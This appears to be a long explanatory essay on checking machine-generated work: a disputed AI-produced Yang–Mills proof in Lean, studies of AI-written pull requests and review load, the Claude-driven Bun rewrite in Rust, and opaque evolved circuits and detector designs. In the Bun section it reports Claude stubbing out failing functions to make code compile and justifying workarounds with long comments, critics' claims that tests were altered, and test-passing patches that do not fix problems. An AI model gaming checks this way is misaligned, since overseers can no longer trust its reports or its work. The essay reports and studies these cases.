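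The committee's statement of 25 November does not mention the footnote. Its answer, in effect, is that the submission passed tests of whether the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory, and a limit that provably passes them is no longer anonymous. Mint reports that the committee judged that the model had cleared the first part of the prize problem. Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion, is one of the five physicists. The problem's wording also helps OpenAI, because it asks for "a" non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory and does not explicitly require a unique one.

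Whether OpenAI can claim the existence half depends largely on what Jaffe and Witten meant by "such as". If they meant the mass gap and the axioms as examples, proving the axioms and enough else about the limit could be sufficient. If they meant that a compactness proof needs both, OpenAI can't claim the existence half without also proving the mass gap, which Witten thinks is a long way off. Even a mass gap wouldn't reliably identify the limit as Yang–Mills, because other theories can have one too, as the commenter on Woit's post notes. Woit's objection shows that it is at least premature to call the existence half solved, but not that the theorem is unimportant.

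The two sides disagree about the informal problem statement that the Lean code is supposed to match. They could agree on every definition in the code, so neither Lean nor a closer reading of the code can help resolve the disagreement. The Navier–Stokes statement explicitly allowed an external force, and people argued about whether it should have, whereas the Yang–Mills dispute is about what the statement allows. Anyone who writes a safety specification in ordinary language and formalizes it later could run into the same problem.

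### The larger claims and the month of secrecy

On 25 November the committee released all the remaining material it had, although it had checked only part of what OpenAI announced. Douglas and colleagues marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems they already knew about and promised assessments later. The unassessed items included the QCD proof and the unified theory, which had been the headline results of the announcement.

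Here too, the theorem may not match the announcement. Jaffe and Witten list three properties that QCD needs if it is to describe the strong force: it must have a mass gap, never let a quark appear alone, and break a certain symmetry in a way that accounts for the behaviour of particles called pions. Woit found none of that physics in the released material. He says the unified theory is a construction based on a symmetry group called SU(5), with no Higgs field. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field separates the weak force from electromagnetism, so Woit concludes that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model. He wrote this after a quick look, and the committee may reach a milder conclusion. But a proof could be valid in every line and still not be about a "completion of the Standard Model" in any sense physicists would recognize.

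Critics also objected to the delay. A group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI on its releases had called for the Yang–Mills details to come out immediately. The committee replied that checking before release had been valuable because it revealed both the weak theorem and the missing credit. It proposed that groups like itself hold material for a short, fixed period and then publish it with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But it accepted that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't set it, and said it would suspend its delays until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

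The committee argues convincingly that checking is valuable, but its argument for secrecy is less convincing. An outside reader could also have spotted the weak theorem, perhaps sooner. OpenAI's broad claims circulated for a month while nobody outside the committee could examine the written proof. A short hold would have done less harm if OpenAI had delayed its announcement until the hold ended.

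The five-person committee offered to look at other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, received several submissions and said it could not promise to review each one. Woit mentions a rival effort by Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who say they have their own existence proof. He describes it as tens of thousands of pages that nobody has checked. A formal version would settle whether such a proof is valid, but someone would still have to compare each new formal statement with the theory it is meant to describe.

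### Explanations written by other AI agents

According to Woit, within hours of the Lean release other groups had started using AI agents to turn the code into written explanations, which they made public. He thought this made it pointless for the committee to keep the 1,147 pages secret and explain them itself.

These explanations are most useful to people who want to learn how the proof works. Such readers can start from a readable outline instead of a million lines of code, and a mistake in the outline wastes their time but doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. If two groups' agents describe the same step differently, readers also know where to look in the code. For this purpose, the agents probably do make review less work.

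An explanation is less certain to save time for someone auditing the statement. Suppose it describes the curvature as the usual one, but the code stores the curvature separately from the field, as the toy-model statement does. An auditor who trusts the explanation will miss the defect. To avoid this, the auditor has to check the explanation against every definition in the code, which takes about as long as reading the definitions without the explanation.

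The agents could help more by writing their explanations as theorems. An agent could state in Lean that the curvature always equals dA + A∧A, prove it from the project's definitions and let the kernel check the proof. The auditor would then read one line and wouldn't need to trust the agent. The Flyspeck team did something similar when it proved that its square root had the familiar properties. People would still have to decide which properties are enough, and physicists haven't agreed on that for Yang–Mills theory.

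## Reviewing machine-written code

The Yang–Mills committee could leave the proof to Lean and concentrate on the statement, but programmers can rarely do the same. A few teams prove their code correct against a formal statement, which may have faults of its own. For most code, the specification is a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the results the program should give. Running the tests is a conformity check, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of, so programmers also do output review by reading each other's code. A developer submits a change as a pull request, colleagues comment on it or approve it, and somebody merges it into the shared code.

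AI agents now write most of the pull requests at some companies. Review might become harder because each change takes more effort to check, or because there are too many changes, even if each is easy. Researchers have measured effort and volume fairly well, but they know much less about how many faults reviewers miss.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each problem, and an automatic grader runs the project's tests on it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would accept these patches. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that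 the projects had merged years earlier, and they did not know which patches were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

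Some of the rejected patches were clear unintended satisfactions because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes the code harder to change and review later.

The maintainers noticed these problems by reading, which supports the argument that small changes take little effort to review. The human patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average. But the maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that earlier reviewers had accepted, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch was faulty. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better instructions might fix much of the poor style.

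The results give little support to the claim that stronger models write less legible code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5, released at about the same time, wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, so readability seems to depend partly on the developer. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments appeared to widen over time, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were state of the art when released.

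Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI explains that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because they were written to validate one particular change. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that a leading model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59% of them. METR checked patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. The samples differ, since OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that models struggled with.

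### The effort of reviewing one change

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After mid-2025, the AI-written ones received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

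That delay isn't a direct measure of effort, because a pull request can spend most of a day waiting for someone to open it. The developers also chose when to use AI, so the changes made with AI may have involved different kinds of work. Late in the study, the company began accepting some changes after only an AI review, which probably makes the measured delay too small.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when they reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in review rounds at their company, though it counted rounds for a whole pull request rather than for each conversation.

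Zhong and colleagues studied review conversations, so their data leave out every change that reviewers approved without comment. Only 6,519 of the conversations involve people reviewing AI-written code. The study can't show whether the extra rounds happened because the code was less readable, because it had more faults or because reviewers trusted the author less.

AI review takes computation too, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, tested whether badly written code takes more tokens to review. They used CodeHealth, an automatic score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has problems such as duplicated logic or deeply nested conditions. Four AI agents reviewed each of 465 agent-written pull requests, and a fifth fixed the problems they raised. The researchers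 ran the whole process with three models.

Each additional CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model, after adjusting for the number of changed lines, the programming language and the project. The typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7, a difference that compounds to between 22% and 35% fewer tokens. The agents used most of the extra tokens during review, where they took more steps on unhealthy code without writing more comments.

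This finding supports the claim that less legible code takes more tokens to review, at least when the reviewer is a machine and CodeHealth is a fair measure of legibility. File length may explain the effect, which disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for file size. The study didn't vary code quality experimentally, so it can't show that cleaning up a file would reduce token use. The researchers also didn't measure whether the extra tokens helped the agents find more faults. They preregistered their analysis, but only after the review agents had started running, and one of the researchers works for CodeScene, which produces the CodeHealth score.

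None of these increases would make review unaffordable, because a company can hire a few more reviewers if each change takes a fifth more effort. But the number of changes grew much faster than the effort needed to review each one.

### Three times as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests per active developer each month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI, based on comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into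 smaller pieces.

Because more people were also contributing, the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change, because they apply to a growing total. Combining them with the growth in volume gives the following approximate numbers:

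| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, so total human effort probably rose. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

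The company reduced the human attention given to each change by accepting less review, and nobody showed that confidence in the code stayed the same. Someone who looked only at reviewer hours per pull request could mistake this for a gain in efficiency.

The growth also can't be traced to stronger models. Anthropic released three new models during the study, and He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each. As a check, they repeated the estimate for a fictional release in August 2025, which appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company's use of AI was rising so steeply that any date would have looked important. The growth is therefore evidence about code that is plentiful and easy to produce, which even a model of constant ability could supply.

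The company is probably close to the best case for output, since it did not limit spending on AI tools. Elsewhere, much of the extra code may never reach users. Bhati describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which AI agents raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Bhati thinks review, testing and other later stages keep the rest from being released. Some of the code may also not have been worth releasing.

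### Faults that get through

He and colleagues looked for signs that less human review had let more faults into the company's code. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

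He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't claim that it held steady. The merge rate would be high if reviewers approved everything. Teams revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, so the revert rate could look low because people read less code and notice fewer faults. The researchers had no data on outages, security holes or how easy the code was to maintain.

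It is unclear how much AI-written code in open-source projects gets no human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones.

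Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reader of the agent's work, but less if they count as an author approving their own.

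Human review is also much less common than average among the people who rely on agents most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of ordinary pull requests had a human reviewer other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower. For "fleet operators", the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But only about half of their pull requests had such a reviewer in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference.

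### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Until May 2026, its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a programming language that requires them to manage memory by hand. Memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes, and the Rust language rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to convert 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising the work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project appearing successful.

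At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The Rust version was about 780,000 lines long by July. At an illustrative 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,950 hours to read it, roughly a working year. Sumner estimates that writing it by hand would have taken three engineers a year, so a full reading would have used up much of the time he saved. He relied on several other checks:

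- **The old program.** Claude translated each Zig file as literally as possible, following a written guide, so there was always an original to compare with.
- **AI reviewers.** Two more copies of Claude compared each new file with its original. Their instructions were only to find faults, and they did not see the conversation in which the first copy had written the code.
- **The compiler.** Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors at one stage, and Claude worked through them.
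- **The test suite.** Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself uses. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the Zig, but mostly watched the process. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. This is a larger version of the sorting program that returns an empty list. Claude had also begun to write suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours. He could spot these workarounds without reading all the code because the long comments were easy to see.

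He merged the new version on 14 May, after every test had passed and he had checked that none had been skipped. The port, including the AI review, cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per original line.

### What people have found since

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig added a file to a list and checked the result. The Rust replacement looks almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check, along with everything inside it, from the version that users get, so the file was never added to the list. The developers' debugging version worked correctly.

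Someone comparing the two lines could easily have missed this, because they would be checking that the lines matched. Other faults were easy to see. In the code that stores long filenames, Claude had used a block size of 64 instead of the original 2,048 and left a comment saying the value was a placeholder until a later phase. The change reduced the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded. A person who read the comment would probably have asked about it.

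Checks continued after the merge, including fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and looks for crashes. Sumner reports that 100 billion fuzzing runs of Bun's parsers led to about 15 fixes. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security problems that the team patched in the week of the merge, but does not state how many the port had created.

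Prisma, an outside company that runs customers' programs on Bun, also found an improvement. It tested a memory leak that eventually crashed the old version, and the Rust version's memory use stayed flat. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, as Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

Critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say the developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out changing them. Some changes would be legitimate. For example, one test required Bun to fail on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed the test because it could read the file. But if the program's author can also edit the tests, someone has to review each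 edit, because passing a weakened test looks the same as passing the original.

A stable release followed on 20 August. Later updates fixed hundreds more problems, including 202 in *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) and 166 in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026). These totals mix old faults, new features and possible mistakes from the port, so they don't show how many faults the process missed.

Nineteen known faults in half a million lines is a good result for a project that nobody read in full. But Bun was a favorable case, because it already had a working version and an enormous test suite. De Moura's suggestion of using a simple program as the specification for a fast one relies on the same advantage. A team building something new has no old program to compare it with. Even Bun's old program was an imperfect specification, and Claude copied at least one of its bugs.

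Producing code this way has also changed Bun's ordinary development. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a longtime user complaining about missed release dates, counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. In the month before he wrote, an automated account made 15,800 commits, compared with Sumner's 790. Many of those pull requests may never need a person's attention, but a person or a program has to decide which ones do.

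### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should make that decision and that people should stop reviewing routine changes. He says human review was never very good and that AI has made it worse.

Monperrus notes that developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working time on review, and that a change can wait more than a day for a useful response. Reviewers mostly suggest small improvements and ask what the author meant, and research at Microsoft found that they rarely catch deep logic errors. An agent can consider the whole file, its history and all the tests together, then write a fix and test it immediately. Monperrus argues that agents can also enforce style, look for security holes and explain changes to the rest of the team, so they can serve every purpose of review at lower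 cost.

He considers having agents write code and people check it a dead end. AI-written code tends to look plausible and consistent, so its faults are the kind people miss when reading. Reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and reviewers have less time for each change, until their approval means almost nothing.

Finally, Monperrus argues that human reviewers add less as agents catch more faults, because fewer remain for a person to find, while the person's time costs as much as before. He believes that for routine changes, human review already costs more than it is worth. He would keep human approval for risky changes, new designs and regulated software, but have developers spend less time reviewing code and more time writing and auditing precise specifications.

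The evidence fits his criticism of human review well. At the company He et al. studied, most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. In laboratory tests, reviewers also accepted many incorrect programs after trying a few simple cases. His evidence that agents are good enough to take over review is weaker. He relies partly on their high SWE-bench scores, which measure how often they write patches that pass tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such patches, and writing a patch is a different task from finding the fault in someone else's.

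Zhong and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers more directly. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those that AI agents made, so they would have to consider about six AI suggestions to find one they wanted, compared with fewer than two from people. The AI suggestions they adopted were associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code than the human ones. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about possible faults or improvements, while people also asked questions, discussed tests and explained things to each other. This suggests that agents do not yet serve every purpose of review.

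A low adoption rate doesn't show that the comments were wrong, because an agent may comment on everything and a busy developer may ignore a correct but minor point. The data end in November 2025, and agents have improved since. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues mention a system at Ericsson that did much better. Developers judged 96% of its 206 findings correct, and 69% of the correct ones important enough to fix.

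*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. Reviews that agents started, or that involved several agents, often led to faster decisions, but most combinations of people and AI did worse than people alone on a set of warning signs. Those signs are weak evidence of missed faults, though. For example, one appears whenever the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, so a project that runs one AI reviewer on everything would trigger it.

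All of this concerns how good the agents' comments are, but Monperrus's last step depends on which faults the agents miss. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults, of which an agent catches 80 and a person catches 60. Those totals don't determine how many more faults would be caught by adding the person. If the person is just as likely to catch the faults the agent missed as the ones it caught, adding the person catches 12 more and leaves 8. If the person catches only faults the agent also caught, adding the person catches nothing more, and Monperrus is right to save the money.

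As a safeguard, Monperrus proposes having several agents review each change and requiring them to agree. A second agent helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Monperrus recognizes that a model may miss the same faults when it reviews code as when it writes it, and suggests using different models. That isn't yet common practice. In the open-source conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the same agent had written the code 94% of the time, and in the Bun port Claude reviewed code that Claude had written. Counts of comments, merges and reverts can't show how often reviewers miss the same faults. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in real changes and recording which ones people and different agents find.

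## Plans and designs that nobody can explain

A programmer with enough time can usually work out what machine-written code does, but some solutions stay mysterious however long an expert studies them. Such solutions do almost no harm in chess, though they sound like the worst case for review. Hardware that nobody understands has caused more trouble, usually because its designers had not measured everything they cared about.

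### Chess wins that grandmasters don't understand

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programs build it backwards, starting with every checkmate position. They then find every position from which the opponent could have delivered mate, then every position from which the losing side can't avoid one of those, and so on. Any positions this process never reaches are draws. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions.

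In one seven-piece position, White can force checkmate in 549 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through some earlier wins of more than 200 moves, thought a grandmaster understood them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

People can trust these moves without understanding them, because a simple program can check every entry. An entry of "mate in 200" is right if some legal move leaves the opponent facing mate in 199 and no move does better. Expert judgment would have been less reliable. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a player with only a king and knight could draw against two bishops by setting up a particular defense. Tablebases show that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves.

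The error can lie in the definition of a win. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, and some tablebases ignore this rule. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position with no pawns in which the winning side needs 517 moves to reach a winning capture. In a tournament, the opponent could claim a draw after fifty. The chess federation FIDE responded to earlier discoveries of this kind by allowing extra moves in certain endings, then went back to fifty in 1992. In correspondence chess, by contrast, players can now claim a win from a tablebase regardless of the rule.

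An auditor who knows the rules of chess can notice this omission without looking at any of the 517 moves. Tablebases also assume a perfect opponent, which is a subtler omission. A losing computer that relies on a tablebase may avoid an ending that no human opponent could win, and so lose faster.

### Designs judged by measurement or simulation

Unlike chess, a physical device has no complete rulebook, so its designers have to choose what to measure. Wireless chips combine ordinary circuits with metal structures, such as antennas and filters, that guide radio waves. In December 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton published a way to design both together. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a metal pattern would handle signals, and used an evolutionary algorithm to vary the patterns and keep the ones with the best predicted behavior. According to Live Science's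 *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, this took hours instead of the weeks human designers would have needed.

The resulting layouts look random. The Engineer quotes Sengupta: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He explains in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* that an advanced chip has more possible layouts than the universe has atoms, so people build a chip from the bottom up, one component at a time. The AI treats the whole chip as a single object.

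The group manufactured a few of the designs and found that they worked. That test is good evidence about whatever the researchers measured, and it doesn't require trusting the neural network or understanding the layout. It is weaker evidence about other conditions, such as heat, years of use or interference from a neighboring component. An engineer can often predict these effects for a familiar antenna from experience with similar ones, but may have to measure each effect for a random-looking pattern. The extra measurement will matter more if such chips become common in products. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) describes a $10 million project, led by Sengupta, to automate chip design for uses that include satellites and self-driving cars.

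Gravitational-wave detectors, which use laser light in arms several kilometers long to measure tiny distortions of space, are too expensive to build just to test a design. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better designs in a simulator (*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, 2023; published in *Physical Review X*, 2025). They began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so one grid can represent many different detectors, including the existing LIGO design. Even a small grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.

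The search rewarded sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies and penalized light powerful enough to damage the equipment. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. The researchers had first tuned Voyager's settings for each frequency range, which made the comparison fairer. Their best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it could detect about 69 times as many collisions.

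Two gaps in the objective produced bad designs. The first arose because the simulator tested sensitivity only at separate frequencies within the range. When the researchers used too few, the search found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. For example, a detector tested only at 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 hertz could score well and still miss a signal at 1,050. The researchers prevented this by testing 100 frequencies. A reviewer could expose such a design by testing it between the original frequencies, without knowing how it worked.

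The second gap was thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings. The researchers had optimized three designs without accounting for it. When they calculated it afterwards, it was unacceptably high where light bounced between mirrors that were close together. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimeters to 5 meters, which allows a wider beam and so reduces the noise, and reran the optimization. These experts knew to check for thermal noise because it is a familiar problem in detector design.

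### Months to explain a detector

Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the raw designs looked like "alien things" and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had proposed them. To make sense of the designs, the researchers used a program that made each mirror as transparent or as reflective as possible and kept the change if sensitivity hardly changed. This removed most of the lasers and many other parts, and the researchers then simplified three designs further by hand.

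Krenn and colleagues link their all-purpose design, which filters its signal through a three-kilometer cavity, to a scheme that physicists had already proposed for reducing quantum noise. It still took months of effort to find out that the search had added a three-kilometer ring to improve performance.

They could also test their explanations. The design for detecting supernovae has two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each. The researchers thought that light pushing on these mirrors amplified the signal. They ran the simulation again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, and a roughly thousandfold amplification disappeared.

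Understanding the designs also made them easier to change. The all-purpose design uses two lasers that have to stay precisely in step, which may be too difficult with current technology. Because the researchers knew what the lasers were for, they could suggest splitting the beam of a single laser instead. But they gave up half the sensitivity of the neutron-star design to get a simpler version. This loss resembles the legibility tax in the experiments with math problems.

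Nobody has yet tested these detectors outside a simulator, and the researchers say it is still unclear how easy they would be to control and how well they would tolerate imperfect parts. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, Krenn says that machines can now find superhuman solutions and that the human task is to understand them. A team that plans to build one of the detectors needs that understanding to know which parts it can safely alter.

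### A circuit tied to one corner of a chip

The detector search could use only the physics in the simulator, but Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate on a real chip. An evolutionary algorithm controlled 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be rewired by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Many people thought this was impossible because the circuit had no clock to time the tones with, and each cell reacts about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

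The score was the difference between the circuit's average output for one tone and its average output for the other. Thompson's measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that passed its input straight through would have earned some points. He corrected for this first, so that such a circuit would earn none.

The run took two to three weeks, with 50 candidates in each generation, and produced a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To find out how it worked, Thompson first removed every cell with no wired path to the output, which left about half of them. Then a program picked cells at random, held each one at a constant value and left it that way if the circuit still performed well. Small effects from several cells could add up undetected, so he also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

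Only 32 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of these constant badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the 10-degree range it had experienced during evolution, but its output became unsteady when he warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

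Whether the circuit met its objective in an unintended way depends on what it was for. Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with the full physics of the chip, and was pleased with the result. A manufacturer who wanted a million copies that worked in any weather would have been very disappointed with the same circuit and the same score.

Later investigators probed the circuit's internal signals, monitored its power use, simulated it and rebuilt it from separate parts, but neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version worked. They found that the circuit was completely inactive during each pulse of the tone, yet responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended. They never fully explained this, though they suspected that some part of the chip was slowly gaining or losing charge.

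They did establish that the circuit returns to the same fixed state in every cycle, so it is very unlikely to run normally for months and then fail because of something that has built up inside it. A reviewer can therefore sometimes settle a specific worry about a design without being able to explain the whole design.

### The oscillator that was a radio

In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a search that did produce something its author hadn't wanted. Paul Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors. The target was 25 kilohertz. For signals above 60 hertz, the score was

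a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency is close to 1 when the signal is steady. Layzell included a because ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Without some reward for producing any output at all, even noise, the search had nothing to build on.

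Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating stably. Those signals stayed steady enough to score well during each two-millisecond test. The scoring formula rewards a strong, steady signal of the right frequency and doesn't require the circuit to generate it.

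Layzell needed only an oscilloscope to reject these circuits, because it showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Explaining the problem took longer. A report quoted in Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) says it took "exhaustive testing" to discover that a long track on the circuit board was acting as the antenna. Since Layzell could reject the circuits without that explanation, the argument that review takes little effort works well here.

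Checking a circuit by watching its output works less well for other circuits from the same laboratory. Some oscillators produced exactly the specified output until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and then stopped. Bird and Layzell report that in earlier experiments, some circuits had come to rely on the oscilloscope as an electrical connection to ground, and failed when somebody disconnected it. Watching such a circuit through the oscilloscope could not have revealed the problem, because the circuit worked only while the oscilloscope was connected.

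These searches were weak by modern standards, which suggests that an optimizer doesn't have to be powerful to produce illegible designs. The circuits were strange largely because the search could use any available physical effect, including ones that engineers normally try to avoid. Bird and Layzell note that restricting the search would make the circuits more transparent but could also rule out useful designs. Someone who can't do a long investigation can choose the restricted search and accept a possibly worse circuit.

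### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Unlike a language model, it writes no reasoning for people to read. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract concepts from the program and find chess positions that illustrate them. The researchers then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn from these positions.

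All four players got better at solving them. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. This evidence is limited, and practice alone could have produced some of the improvement. Still, it supports the conclusion of Schut and colleagues that some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to people but understandable to them.

This result is better than one might expect from the tablebases. A concept applies to many positions, so a player can learn it from a few examples and use it elsewhere. A 549-move win may contain no such pattern, which would leave little to teach. The students were also among the best players in the world, and they only had to choose the right move in selected positions, which is easier than explaining everything AlphaZero does. A reviewer auditing a whole game would still find moves that none of the extracted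 concepts covered.

### When opacity does harm

Failing to understand a solution is harmless when the objective includes everything the reviewer cares about. A tablebase that accounts for the fifty-move rule covers nearly everything that matters in tournament chess. But passing a signal test isn't enough for a chip if its buyer also cares whether it works in the cold.

Such omissions in a specification are also harder to find when the design is opaque. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a resistor and a capacitor, so an engineer who looks at the circuit can tell that the specification should cover how those two parts behave when hot. The diagram of Layzell's oscillators would have given an engineer no reason to test them with the soldering iron unplugged.

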